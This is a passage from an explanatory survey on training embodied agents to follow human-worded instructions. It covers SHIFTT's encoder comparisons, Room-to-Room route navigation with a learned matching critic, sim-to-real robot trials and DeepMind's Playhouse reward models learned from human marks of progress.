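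The putting task is harder to carry out but involves fewer object names. The room holds three movable objects, a bed and a tray, and the instruction has the form "Put a X on the Y". The reward is 1 if X comes to rest on Y after the agent has let go. Putting X anywhere else, or another object on the bed or tray, ends the episode with no reward. Putting a random object on a random destination succeeds one time in six, since there are three objects and two destinations. To learn this task, the agent also had to practise two easier ones, finding the same objects and putting one thing near another. Training took 30 million episodes, or about three days.

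### How people supplied the wording

For the finding task, 40 annotators entered a room with one object in it and had to type the object's name with an article, such as "a kettle", rather than a description. The test program then put this name after "Find", so the names alone account for the growth in this task's vocabulary from 82 words to 557.

For the putting task, annotators wrote the whole sentence. They saw one red object and a white bed or tray, and had to ask somebody to place the red object on the white one without mentioning colour or size. Hill and colleagues showed them three sample answers, including "Place the cup onto the table", and asked them to vary their language.

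Showing people a scene is closer to real use than giving them a template to paraphrase, because someone who instructs a robot is looking at a room. It also captures people's mistakes about what an object is. But the agent's room could contain objects that the annotators didn't see. A person who sees only a toy train can reasonably call it "a toy vehicle", but the agent might get that description in a room that also holds a car and a bus. Some of the ambiguity in the test therefore comes from how Hill and colleagues collected the sentences, and people who could see all three objects might have been more specific.

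Hill and colleagues also ran a more controlled test, in which they kept the template and replaced only its nouns with synonyms that native speakers had suggested. "Put a mug on the tray" became "Put a cup on the box".

### Encoders and simulated typing errors

The encoder is the part of the agent that turns a sentence into numbers the policy can use. Hill and colleagues kept the rest of the agent as similar as possible and compared several encoders:

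- The random-vector encoder gives each word or piece of a word a fixed list of 768 random numbers and averages the lists. This loses the word order, and "cup" is no closer to "mug" than to "bed".
- The word-level encoder learns a vector for each whole word during reinforcement learning. To this encoder, "atub" is just an unknown word.
- The subword encoder also learns from scratch, but it splits text into pieces from BERT's vocabulary of 30,000. A misspelled word may then share pieces with a familiar one.
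- Pretrained word vectors come from BERT's input layer. Similar words have similar vectors, but a word has the same vector in every sentence.
- The full BERT model produces vectors that depend on the whole sentence. The simplest version averages them. Other versions pass them through an attention layer, which learns during reinforcement learning how much weight to give each word. In the cross-modal version, this layer also receives the output of the vision network, so that the agent can link words directly to what it sees.

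Hill and colleagues kept BERT's weights frozen throughout because they expected that millions of updates on template sentences would fit BERT to the templates and weaken what it had learned from human text.

In some runs, a program also added typing errors to the training sentences by replacing each character, with probability 0.01, with a neighbouring one on the keyboard. "Put a mug on the tray" has 16 letters, so about 15 per cent of its copies (1 − 0.99¹⁶) contained at least one wrong letter. The program did not simulate missing spaces or wrong words, and the test sentences stayed as people had typed them.

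### Results

The table gives the share of 1,000 test episodes in which each agent succeeded. "Both synonyms" means that the object and the destination in the template each had a new name.

| Encoder | Finding: template | Finding: synonym | Finding: human wording | Putting: template | Putting: both synonyms | Putting: human wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random choice) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
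| Random vectors | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| Word-level | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.36 |
| Word-level, typing errors | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.45 |
| Subword | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| Subword, typing errors | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.97 | 0.13 | 0.56 |
| Pretrained word vectors | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| BERT, averaged | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
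| BERT, cross-modal attention | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| BERT, cross-modal attention, typing errors | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Human players | – | – | 0.75 | – | – | 0.69 |

On the putting task, every agent scored between 0.97 and 0.99 on template sentences but only between 0.36 and 0.70 on human sentences. Testing with templates alone would not have shown this difference.

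### Why the synonym test and the human test rank agents differently

On the putting task, the ranking of the encoders depended on the test. Averaged BERT did far better than the subword encoder with typing errors when both nouns were synonyms (0.57 against 0.13), but worse on human sentences (0.49 against 0.56). Which test was harder also depended on the encoder. The word-level encoder did much better on human sentences than on double synonyms (0.36 against 0.03), while averaged BERT did worse.

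The likely reason is that people often use the same noun as the template. Of the four human requests for the mug in the first section's table, three contain "mug" and the other contains "cup". An agent that knows no synonyms can still pick up the right object when the noun is unchanged, but it has to cope with differences in the rest of the sentence, such as a different verb, an extra adjective, "in" for "on" or a typo. The double-synonym test instead puts two unfamiliar nouns in an otherwise familiar, correctly spelled sentence. That suits BERT, which was trained on text where "mug" and "cup" appear in similar contexts. In the finding task, where people supplied only a name, the averaged BERT agent came first on both tests.

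Without simulated typing errors in training, BERT hardly helped with human-written sentences for the putting task. Its versions scored 0.43 to 0.54, compared with 0.42 for a subword encoder trained from scratch. Adding typing errors raised the cross-modal version's score from 0.43 to 0.70. It also raised that version's double-synonym score from 0.47 to 0.70, although that test contains no typing errors. Hill and colleagues conclude that the errors both taught the agent to tolerate bad spelling and kept the trainable attention layer from overfitting to the exact template strings. Knowledge of word meanings from text and variation in the training sentences therefore seem to work together, and an agent with only one of them does much worse on the human sentences.

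The scores don't show which part of a sentence an agent got wrong. For instance, the agent with averaged BERT scored 0.49, which is about what an agent would score if it always chose the right object but picked between the bed and the tray at random.

### What a human score of 0.69 means

To estimate how well a person could do, Hill and colleagues had five new testers play the agent's part for twenty episodes of each task. The testers succeeded in 75 per cent of the finding episodes and 69 per cent of the putting episodes. They had trouble with unclear requests like the one for "a toy", with objects that look alike (the car and the bus) and, rarely, with the controls.

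The best agents matched these scores, with 0.76 on finding and 0.70 on putting. But with a hundred episodes, the margin of error is about nine percentage points, so the agents could be somewhat better or worse than people. The testers were also new to the game, while the agents had practised with the same objects for millions of episodes.

Hill and colleagues infer that the best agents must be close to perfect wherever they have a reasonable chance. The averages do not establish this, because an agent can fail on clear requests and make up the difference by guessing correctly on unclear ones. Suppose that 30 of 100 putting requests are too unclear for anyone. An agent would succeed on 5 of them by guessing blindly, or on 10 if it knew the destination and guessed only the object. If it succeeded on 70 requests in total, it would have carried out only 60 to 65 of the 70 clear ones.

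This also makes it hard to measure further progress. An agent that understood people perfectly might score little more than 0.7, and a higher score could come from learning the annotators' habits, such as calling the tray a box. A more informative test would first have several people try each request, then report the agent's success separately on the requests that most people could carry out.

### What stayed artificial

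SHIFTT's human sentences all refer to a very small world. The putting task has two destinations, and the paper lists 13 movable objects. Each task also requires only one kind of action. "Place", "move", "drop" and "keep" all ask for the same action, so the agent can ignore the verb. It can even choose the destination by whether the sentence mentions a bed. SHIFTT has no requests such as "Take the mug off the tray", which would test whether the agent understands the verb.

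Adding that request would require new reward code and more training, because SHIFTT uses a separate hand-written reward function for each spatial relation. The method therefore lets people word a goal in more ways but doesn't give them more goals. The agent also encountered people's wording only after training, so it could not learn from its failures with real users.

### Language models throughout the agent

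In SHIFTT, BERT encodes the instruction and a small network trained from scratch does everything else. Later agents use the pretrained model for the policy as well. *Large Language Models as Generalizable Policies for Embodied Tasks* (Szot, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaRP, an agent that feeds the instruction and camera images into a frozen language model, LLaMA-7B. The only trained parts are small networks that convert images into the language model's input and its output into actions. LLaRP learned to rearrange objects in simulated houses by reinforcement learning with a programmed reward. It chose among 70 ready-made skills, such as `pick(apple)`, so it did not have to learn motor control.

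LLaRP succeeded on 42 per cent of 1,000 new instructions in unseen houses. On those that reworded a familiar task, such as "Find the round red fruit and put it in the fridge", it reached 38 per cent. An agent closer to SHIFTT's design, which used a language model only to encode the instruction, reached 23 per cent, and a smaller network of LLaRP's type trained from scratch reached 16 per cent. However, all these instructions, including the reworded ones, came from templates.

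Many recent robot policies are vision-language-action models, which start from a model pretrained on images and text and then learn to output robot actions, mostly by imitation. Google DeepMind's game-playing agent SIMA 2 likewise gets its language ability from a Gemini model. But the robot policies often lose much of their pretrained ability to handle different wordings when they learn to act.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-Para*, measured how paraphrasing instructions affects success on simulated tabletop tasks from LIBERO, a benchmark that normally uses the same sentence for a task in training and testing. They paraphrased the sentences in 4,092 ways, and the success rates of seven policies fell by 23 to 52 percentage points. Synonyms for objects lowered success rates the most. Freezing the pretrained model, as Hill and colleagues had done, did not prevent the drop. The success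 rate of a policy called π0.5 fell from 97.6 to 71.4 per cent when the whole policy had been trained on the tasks, and from 78.6 to 39.1 per cent when only its action network had.

*IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) reports that newer policies' success rates on the same test range from 51 to 82 per cent, and that the policies that cope best with visual changes are not the ones that cope best with paraphrases. A stable score does not always mean that a policy understands the new wording, since *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) found that some robots succeed while ignoring the instruction.

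Varied training sentences still help, as they did in SHIFTT. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports that paraphrasing lowered the success rate of a policy called OpenVLA from 85.6 to 47.6 per cent. The loss disappeared after further training on 210 phrasings of the policy's ten tasks, while the same amount of extra training on the original sentences left a loss of 32 points. After the varied training, the largest remaining loss was about 7 points, on sentences with typing errors and odd capitals, which that training had not included. A language model wrote all the paraphrases, and one of the researchers judged that about a third of them changed the task, so these results are weaker evidence about human wording than SHIFTT's.

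A new word can also make a robot fail at a task even when the robot goes to the right object. *Meaning Reaches Object Choice but Not Completion* (Kurihara and Sunamoto, 2026) tested a policy called GR00T N1.7 in a scene with two bowls, one on a stove and one on a cabinet. When "cabinet" was replaced with synonyms such as "sideboard", the robot went to the correct bowl in 223 of 250 episodes and never to the other one, but it completed the task in only 169. With the original wording, it completed the task in all 50 episodes. Made-up words brought it to the correct bowl in just 4 of 150 episodes, so the meaning of the synonyms clearly affected where it went. SHIFTT's single success rate would not distinguish failing to reach the correct bowl from reaching it and then failing to complete the task.

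Watts and Cui (2026) ran the closest recent counterpart to SHIFTT's human test in *Rephrase Before You Act*. They showed people videos of a simulated robot completing 12 tasks and had them type requests addressed to an adult, a child or a robot. They collected 363 different phrases and left the typing errors in. Although the policy, π0, had already trained on rephrased instructions, it succeeded on 23.0 per cent of the human requests, compared with 36.1 per cent for the standard wording. The 36.1 per cent figure is based on only one sentence per task.

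Watts and Cui then changed the requests instead of the policy. A language model rewrote each request using rules learned from the policy's earlier successes and failures, such as keeping "plate" and never using "dish". This raised success on the human requests to about 28 per cent.

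## Room-to-Room: human route directions in scanned buildings

Hill and colleagues' agents were given human-written instructions only in the final test. Room-to-Room, a benchmark for following route directions, uses them in both training and testing, and its images are photographs of real buildings. Anderson, Wu and colleagues (2017) introduced the benchmark in *Vision-and-Language Navigation*. They simplified movement instead, so the agent jumps between fixed points and never has to handle an object.

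### Buildings, routes and directions

The buildings come from Matterport3D, a collection of scans of 90 buildings, including houses, hotels, offices and churches, with 10,800 panoramas taken about 2.25 metres apart. For each building, Anderson and colleagues made a graph by linking neighbouring camera positions wherever a robot could get from one to the other. Each graph has 117 positions on average, and each position has about four links. The agent turns its camera and picks a linked position that it can see. The simulator then puts it there directly, so it can't bump into a table or get stuck in a doorway.

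A program created the routes by picking a start and a goal, usually in different rooms, and keeping the shortest path between them if it was at least 5 metres long and took four to six jumps. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, then watched a fly-through of each path and wrote directions for "a smart robot". More than 400 workers wrote 21,567 instructions, three for each of the 7,189 paths.

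One instruction begins "Head upstairs and walk past the piano through an archway directly in front". The robot should then turn right where the hallway ends and "wait by the moose antlers hanging on the wall". The average instruction has 29 words. The whole set uses about 3,100 different words, a hundred times as many as BabyAI, and some 1,900 of them occur fewer than five times. This is the long tail that Luketina and colleagues described. The workers also chose different levels of detail. For a path that ends at an office, one gave the room number, 359, while another wrote only "Go into the first room on your left". Some instructions contain slips, such as "Walk straight passed bathtub", and a few workers confused left and right.

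An episode counts as a success if the agent chooses to stop less than 3 metres from the goal, measured along the graph, which is about the length of one jump. The direction the agent faces at the end doesn't matter, and neither does its route, because many of the instructions leave the route open. As in Hill and colleagues' human tests, the goal was chosen before the instruction was written, so the scoring code only has to compare two positions.

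Anderson and colleagues split their data by building, with 61 buildings for training, 11 for validation and 18 for the final test. Their first agent, which learned by imitating shortest paths, succeeded on 38.6 per cent of new instructions in the training buildings, but on 21.8 per cent in the validation buildings and 20.4 per cent in the test buildings. In the test buildings, people using the same simulator succeeded on 86.4 per cent of instructions, and an agent that turned in a random direction and made five moves succeeded on 13.2 per cent.

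### A critic that reconstructs the instruction

The 3-metre rule is easy to compute, but it can be a misleading reward. An agent that wanders to the goal by the wrong route gets full credit, while one that follows every direction but stops slightly too early gets none. *Reinforced Cross-Modal Matching and Self-Supervised Imitation Learning for Vision-Language Navigation* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2018) added a learned reward meant to favour the agent that follows the directions.

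The learned reward comes from a network called the matching critic. It processes the views and actions along the agent's path and estimates how probable each word of the instruction is, given that path. If the agent went upstairs and passed a piano, "upstairs" and "piano" should be probable. The score is

V(X, τ) = p(X | τ),

where X is the instruction and τ the path, with an adjustment for the instruction's length. Long instructions would otherwise get tiny scores: if each of 29 words had a probability of 0.5, the whole instruction would have a probability of about two in a billion.

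Wang and colleagues trained the critic on human instructions paired with correct paths, then froze it. The critic needs no examples of failure, so it avoids AGILE's problem with mislabelled successes. But without instructions paired with wrong paths, it has no direct way to learn which mistakes matter.

The policy first learned by imitation. Reinforcement learning then used three rewards:

- Progress: each move earns the number of metres by which it brings the agent closer to the goal, or loses the number by which it takes the agent further away.
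- Arrival: the last step earns 1 if the agent is within 3 metres of the goal and 0 otherwise.
- Match: the critic's score for the whole path, multiplied by a fixed weight δ, counts towards every action on the path.

The training signal for the action at step t is therefore

A_t = r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} + … + δV(X, τ),

where each r is a progress or arrival reward and γ is 0.95. Suppose that the agent starts 10 metres from the goal, jumps to points 8, 5 and 2 metres away, and stops. For the first jump, the programmed part is 2 + 0.95 × 3 + 0.95² × 3 + 0.95³ × 1 ≈ 8.4, nearly all of it for progress. The programmed part requires the goal's position, whereas the critic needs only the instruction and the path.

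### What the critic added

The table shows success rates in per cent on the validation instructions as Wang and colleagues added the rewards.

| Training | Familiar buildings | New buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 66.9 | 37.7 |
| Imitation, then programmed rewards | 67.6 | 40.6 |
| Imitation, then programmed rewards and critic | 67.4 | 42.5 |

The critic added 1.9 percentage points in new buildings, or about 45 of the 2,349 instructions, and made no real difference in familiar ones. A gain this small could easily change from one training run to the next.

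A second experiment used the critic without the programmed rewards. The trained agent practised in the new buildings, where it had instructions but no goal positions. For each instruction, it tried several paths and learned to imitate the one the critic scored highest. Success in the test buildings rose from 43.1 to 60.5 per cent, and the average path shortened from 15.2 to 9.5 metres. The critic was the only source of feedback, so its scores must contain information about which paths are right. Part of the gain may also come from getting to know the buildings, and Wang and colleagues warn against comparing the result with those of agents that had no such practice. However, a robot in a new home could practise in the same way.

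The critic also produces false positives. In one example, the agent had to go down some stairs and wait in the laundry room. It took the stairs correctly but did not recognise the laundry room, and it stopped 5.5 metres from the goal. The critic scored this path 0.54, and scored a path that followed a different instruction perfectly 0.53. Most of the words in the first instruction describe the stairs and the turns, so a mistake at the end lowers the score only slightly. Choosing among several paths for one instruction avoids comparing scores across instructions, but a fixed threshold like AGILE's would treat both paths alike.

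*Path-level Hindsight Instructions for Semantic Exploration in Vision-Language Navigation* (2026) uses a similar score for a different purpose. It writes a new instruction to fit the path the agent actually took, much as Chan and colleagues relabelled failed episodes in Doom. A learned score then compares the landmarks in that instruction with the images along the path, and the agent learns more from pairs that match well.

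### Walking instead of jumping

Krantz, Wijmans and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond the Nav-Graph*, argued that the graph gave agents the layout of the walkable routes, perfect travel between points, and exact knowledge of their own position. They moved the same human directions into Habitat, a simulator with continuous movement. At each step, the agent goes forward 0.25 metres, turns 15 degrees or stops, and it sees only through a forward-facing colour and depth camera. Paths take 56 actions on average. About 77 per cent of the original paths could be converted, and the rest failed because of holes in the scans or furniture that had been moved.

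Their best agent succeeded on 32 per cent of the instructions in new buildings. A simpler agent reached 20 per cent, and the same network trained without any instructions reached 17 per cent, so the simpler agent gained very little from the language. Walking forward in a random direction succeeded 3 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent for a similar strategy on the graph, so the graph evidently helps even an agent that ignores the instructions.

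For a direct comparison, Krantz and colleagues translated their best agent's paths back into jumps and entered them on the original leaderboard. The agent scored 24 per cent. Wang and colleagues' agent, which has a similar design, scored 43 per cent, and the best agent that Krantz and colleagues listed scored 51 per cent. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because about a fifth of the original paths are impossible in the continuous buildings and count as failures. Krantz and colleagues still found a clear gap after allowing for this and for errors in the translation.

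### From the simulator to an office

Anderson, Shrivastava and colleagues (2020), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer for Vision-and-Language Navigation*, used an agent trained on Room-to-Room to control a TurtleBot2, an inexpensive wheeled robot, to which they added a 360-degree camera and a laser scanner. They tested it in a 325-square-metre office that the agent had never seen. Online workers wrote 111 new directions for the office, which other people could follow 93 per cent of the time. The researchers also scanned the office to compare the robot with the same agent in simulation.

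| Setting | Success rate (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Simulator, images from the scanning camera | 55.9 |
| Simulator, images from the robot's camera | 49.5 |
| The same, after training with randomly altered colours | 52.0 |
| Robot with a prior map | 46.8 |
| Robot without a prior map | 22.5 |

After the colour training, the robot's poorer camera accounts for a loss of about 4 percentage points. Anderson and colleagues attribute another 5 mainly to the robot stopping slightly away from the expected viewpoints. With only 111 instructions, each rate has a margin of error of up to nine points, so these two differences are uncertain, but losing the map had a much larger effect.

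The "map" was a floor plan made with the laser scanner, plus a graph of viewpoints like the one in the simulator. Without it, a second network had to propose places to go, using the camera and the laser. It sometimes proposed the spiral staircase, and it missed narrow gaps between pieces of furniture. One of the directions starts "Go between the first and second bookshelves", which the agent cannot follow if the gap is not among the options, however well it interprets the words. The agent and the directions were the same with and without the map, so most of the final drop came from problems with movement rather than language.

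Anderson and colleagues proposed training agents on low-level movements so that they would not need these suggestions. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Vision-Language Navigation in Continuous Environments* (2026) does this with a car-like robot that has neither a graph nor a 360-degree view. With some further training on real data, its SPL score was about 19 per cent lower in reality than in simulation. SPL multiplies each success by the length of the shortest path divided by the length of the path taken.

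### Results in 2025 and 2026

On the original graph, agents have caught up with people on SPL but can still trail them on success rate. *Bootstrapping Language-Guided Navigation Learning with Self-Refining Data Flywheel* (2024) reports the first agent to beat the human SPL of 76 per cent. SPL penalises long routes, and people take longer routes than agents. *Robust Vision-Language Navigation with Awareness of Instruction-Execution Progress* (2026) reports a success rate of 74 per cent in the test buildings, compared with 86.4 per cent for people.

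Progress in the continuous version has been faster. The best agents are now vision-language models that first learn by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. In 2025, *VLN-R1* reached about 30 per cent, and *ActiveVLN*, which learned from its own attempts in the simulator, reached 50 per cent. Results since then are much higher:

- Majumdar, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robostral Navigate*, a model from the French company Mistral, raised success in new buildings from 73.4 to 77.4 per cent with reinforcement learning.
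- Hong, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *SimpleVLN*, raised it from 69.2 to 76.7 per cent. Their model also went from 64.0 to 80.1 per cent on the continuous version of Room-Across-Room.
- *Revisiting Topological Graphs for Macro Action based Closed-loop Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a smaller gain, from 65.1 to 68.1 per cent.

*Room-Across-Room* (2020) is a larger successor to Room-to-Room, with 126,000 instructions that people spoke in English, Hindi or Telugu while moving along the path. According to *X-Nav Technical Report* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the best system on the continuous version of Room-Across-Room now matches the human success rate.

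The two models with the highest scores on Room-to-Room were trained with programmed rewards. Mistral's model receives −max(2, d), where d is the distance in metres from its final position to the goal. Stopping 9 metres away earns −9, while any stop within 2 metres earns −2, so the model gains nothing by moving closer once it is within 2 metres. Hong and colleagues give 1 for success and 0 for failure. In a smaller experiment, this reward led to 70.1 per cent success, compared with 68.9 per cent for one that also took detours into account. A language model wrote the directions for their reinforcement learning stage, but people wrote many of those used for imitation and all of those in the test.

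Reinforcement learning is only part of the reason for the improvement. In one of Hong and colleagues' smaller models, a stage of imitation learning that added corrected examples based on the model's own mistakes raised success from 57.9 to 65.4 per cent, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 73.8. General models have also become good at the task without any navigation training. *EmbodiedBrain* (2026) lists a "minimal agent" of this kind at 78 per cent, though on only 100 episodes.

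These scores may slightly overestimate performance in a completely new building. The server that scored the hidden test set closed in January 2026, as *PoseVLN* (2026) notes, so researchers now report results on the validation buildings, which they also use to choose between versions of a model. Mistral's 77.4 per cent is the highest score its model reached on those buildings during the reinforcement learning run. In that evaluation, the simulator's route finder also moved the agent between the points the agent had chosen, which restored one of the three advantages that Krantz and colleagues had removed.

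### Recent trials on robots

Few robot trials give a success rate that can be compared with the one from simulation. Majumdar and colleagues ran the same model on two very different robots, and Hong and colleagues used a four-legged one, but both groups show examples instead of success rates. *From Routes to Steps* (2026) describes a more systematic test, with 33 trials of nine indoor and outdoor tasks on a four-legged robot that had no additional real-world training. A trial succeeded if the robot stopped at a predefined destination without help.

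Huang and colleagues, at the robot company AgiBot, had a humanoid robot walk 96.6 metres from an office lobby to a shop in a neighbouring building. Their navigation model used only the robot's built-in colour camera and no map. They demonstrated a single mission, which doesn't show how often the robot would succeed. They also explain why benchmark scores are a poor guide to performance on such a walk. A benchmark episode covers 10 to 15 metres in one building, where the camera stays level, every step goes exactly as commanded and nobody gets in the way. The benchmark also counts stopping 3 metres short as a success, while a robot sent to a shop has to reach the entrance.

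Knowing the site in advance still helps, as it did in 2020. Although the robot carries no map, Huang and colleagues trained its model on a few hundred routes in a digital copy of the lobby, built from a scan. Adding examples of how to recover from mistakes raised success in the digital copy from 40 to 80 per cent.

Language also remains a source of error. *Do Vision-Language-Action Foundation Models Generalize to Mobile Robot Navigation?* (Salimpour and Hazara, 2026) trains five policies to drive a mobile robot, then tests them under changed conditions. Naming a different target or changing the order of the commands generally hurt performance more than new scenes and camera views did.

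### Why arrival is easy to check

Route directions are unusually easy to score compared with other requests, because success depends only on the agent's final distance from the goal. The same few lines of code can score all 21,567 instructions, and they can also work outside a simulator. In the office, Anderson and colleagues used a laser map to track the robot's position, with an error of roughly a tenth of the 3-metre limit for success. The scoring program used this map even in trials where the robot itself had no map.

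The check is easy partly because it doesn't cover most of the instruction. An agent still succeeds if it skips the piano, takes another staircase and stops 2.9 metres from the antlers. This is acceptable for directions, since someone who asks for a route mainly wants to reach the destination.

Most household requests can't be scored by measuring the distance to a single goal position. "Tidy the table", for example, has many acceptable results, and the speaker might reject some that look tidy to other people.

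## The Playhouse: rewards learned from human judgement of free requests

People watching an agent tidy a table can usually tell whether it did a good job, even if they cannot define "tidy". Between 2020 and 2022, DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team turned such judgements into a reward. People typed requests of their own choosing in a simulated house, raters marked where an agent made progress or went wrong, and the team trained a reward model on these marks. People supplied both the wording of the requests and the definition of success, but the agent's vision and movement were only as complex as those in a simple video game.

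### Setters and solvers

*Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Playroom, a few simulated rooms full of toys and furniture. The same group replaced it with the larger Playhouse in *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021). Its adjoining rooms include a living room, a pantry and a bathroom, and a program rearranges the rooms, furniture and objects for every episode. Each player controls a virtual robot that can walk, look around, and grip, turn, push or pull an object. The players can also type messages to each other. An agent receives these messages and a 96 × 72 pixel image, the same size as in SHIFTT.

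One player, the setter, makes requests, and the other, the solver, carries them out. To collect demonstrations, the researchers had people play both parts. The setter usually got a prompt, such as "Ask the other player to bring you one or more objects", sometimes with an extra condition, such as referring to objects by colour. The setter then explored the house and worded a request that suited the house. In some episodes there was no prompt, and one setter asked the solver to "hit the tennis ball off the stool so that it rolls near the clock".

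This procedure gives people more freedom than the human tests of SHIFTT or the collection of Room-to-Room, where a program chose the goal and people only put it into words. In the Playhouse, the setter both chooses the goal and words it, so there is no stored goal for code to check.

The 2021 data consist of about 310,000 five-minute episodes, or almost three years of play, with 778,808 different instructions that average eight words. The later test requests, which setters typed to agents, include "Bring me eatables from pantry room", "Put the train engine on the wardrode?" and "Lift the red color object which flies in the air in bedroom". At least one, "Eat two fruits which are in pantry room", is impossible for a robot with only a gripper.

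Some requests were ambiguous even to people. In one Playroom episode, a setter looked at a red toy aeroplane and typed "please lift the object next to the magenta table". The solver found a blue keyboard beside the table and lifted it. Abramson and colleagues count the episode as a success, since the solver followed the instruction as written. A program that had stored the aeroplane as the goal would have scored it as a failure.

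DeepMind later took free-form instructions from research environments into commercial video games. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (2024) introduced this project, which led to SIMA 2.

### What goes wrong when code is the judge

The researchers did write code to judge six simple tasks, which they used as a quick check on their agents. Three are instructions to go to an object, lift an object, or put one object near another. The other three are questions about what colour an object is, whether an object exists, and how many there are. Each task uses a template, such as "Put the X near the Y".

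Even these tasks were hard to score. An agent asked for a colour may correctly answer "light blue", "cyan" or "sky blue", so the scoring code has to anticipate every acceptable answer. For lifting, the designer must decide how high an object must be raised, and whether the same height should apply to a table. Abramson and colleagues report that correcting the scoring rule for counting changed the measured score by up to 30 per cent. People did not get perfect scores either, partly because their idea of a finished task differed from the programmed one.

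A programmed definition can also be precise and still wrong. DeepMind's *Building interactive agents in video game worlds* (2022) gives the example request "Put the ball close to the box". The position closest to the box may be inside it, but the speaker probably wants the ball next to it. If code rewarded the shortest distance, reinforcement learning would teach the agent to put the ball in the box.

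### Imitation before judgement

Human judgements would provide little information at the start of training, because an untrained agent moves at random and fails almost every time. If it succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, a rater has to watch about 1,000 attempts to see one success. A verdict of success or failure on such an agent carries at most 0.011 bits of information on average, compared with 1 bit when successes and failures are equally common.

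Abramson and colleagues therefore trained their agents by imitation first. They also tried a reward learned with GAIL, which favoured behaviour that looked human. On the simple task of putting a named object on a bed, agents trained with GAIL alone learned nothing, but GAIL helped when combined with direct copying of human actions. A reward for looking human also differs from a reward for success, because it gives no credit for doing the task better than the people in the recordings.

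The 2021 agent learned by copying human solvers, with an auxiliary task of recognising whether an image and a sentence came from the same episode. People who gave it live requests judged more than 70 per cent of the interactions successful, 75 per cent of the rate for human solvers. It could do some things the researchers had never specified, including tidying a room and asking clarifying questions.

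Unlike SHIFTT's agents, this one had no language model trained on ordinary text, so it had to learn every word from the recorded play. It did not understand new nouns or verbs without examples. Learning to deal with a drum took up to 12 more hours of human play, and learning the command to "clear" a surface took about an hour.

### Marking progress and mistakes

The main study of learned rewards is *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), by the same group. It starts from the imitation agent and adds judgements of three kinds of recording. In the first, both players are people. In the second, a person makes requests of the agent. In the third, another person watches the agent, takes control when it fails, finishes the task and hands control back, so the recording shows both the mistake and its correction.

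Raters watched the recordings from the solver's viewpoint and could move back and forth through them. They marked a moment as positive if the solver completed the request or got closer to completing it, and as negative if it made a clear mistake or did something irrelevant. For the request "put the orange duck on the shelf in the bedroom", their written guidance counted picking up the duck, entering the bedroom and placing the duck on the shelf as positive, and picking up a different object or wandering into another room as negative.

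This guidance also counts knocking over other objects as negative, although the request doesn't mention them. SHIFTT's scoring code would have ignored such damage. Human marks can therefore include a speaker's unstated preferences in the reward, at least those that raters notice.

The team collected 5,104,000 marks on 364,690 episodes, or about 14 per episode. Most episodes had only one rater, so the reward model often learned from one person's opinion of what counts as progress.

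This kind of data avoids two of AGILE's difficulties. People identify the failures, so the reward model doesn't have to treat a competent agent's successes as negative examples. The raters judge video from the solver's own camera, so successes and failures share a viewpoint, which they wouldn't if the successes were goal photographs taken by a person.

### From marks to a reward

Reward models often learn from a person watching two attempts and saying which is better. This works when the attempts start from the same situation. Two Playhouse episodes have different rooms, requests and conversations, so it makes little sense to compare a good answer about a lamp in one with a half-built tower in another. Abramson and colleagues therefore compare two moments of the same episode. A positive mark between them means the rater prefers the later moment, and a negative mark means the rater prefers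 the earlier one.

The Inter-temporal Bradley-Terry model turns these preferences into numbers. It is named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, whose 1952 model of comparisons it adapts. Let xₜ stand for everything the solver has seen, together with the dialogue, up to time t. The reward model gives xₜ a number U(xₜ), called its utility. For an earlier moment t₁ and a later moment t₂, the probability that a rater prefers the later one is

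P(t₂ preferred to t₁) = σ(U(x at t₂) − U(x at t₁)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the sigmoid. If the two utilities are equal, the probability is 0.5. If the later one is higher by 2, the probability is 0.88. Training takes pairs of moments from an episode and applies one of three losses:

- If all the marks between the moments are positive, the loss is −log σ(U(x at t₂) − U(x at t₁)), which is small when utility has risen.
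- If they are all negative, the loss is −log σ(U(x at t₁) − U(x at t₂)), which is small when utility has fallen.
- If there are no marks, the loss is a constant times the squared difference in utility, which keeps the utility steady while nothing important happens.

Training skips pairs with both kinds of mark between them, because it is unclear which moment the rater would prefer overall.

The agent's reward at each step is the change in utility,

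r_t = U(x at t+1) − U(x at t).

The table below is a worked example of the duck request, using invented utilities. Each row gives the change from the row above, and the last column gives the model's probability that a rater prefers the new moment.

| Moment | Utility | Reward since the last row | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request arrives | 0.0 | – | – |
| The agent picks up the duck | 1.0 | +1.0 | 0.73 |
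| It enters the bedroom | 1.5 | +0.5 | 0.62 |
| It drops the duck on the floor | 0.5 | −1.0 | 0.27 |
| It picks the duck up again | 1.5 | +1.0 | 0.73 |
| It puts the duck on the shelf | 3.0 | +1.5 | 0.82 |

If a rater marks the drop as negative, the loss for the moments just before and after it is −log 0.73 ≈ 0.31. If the model had raised the utility by 1.0 at the drop, the loss would have been 1.31, and training would have lowered the later utility.

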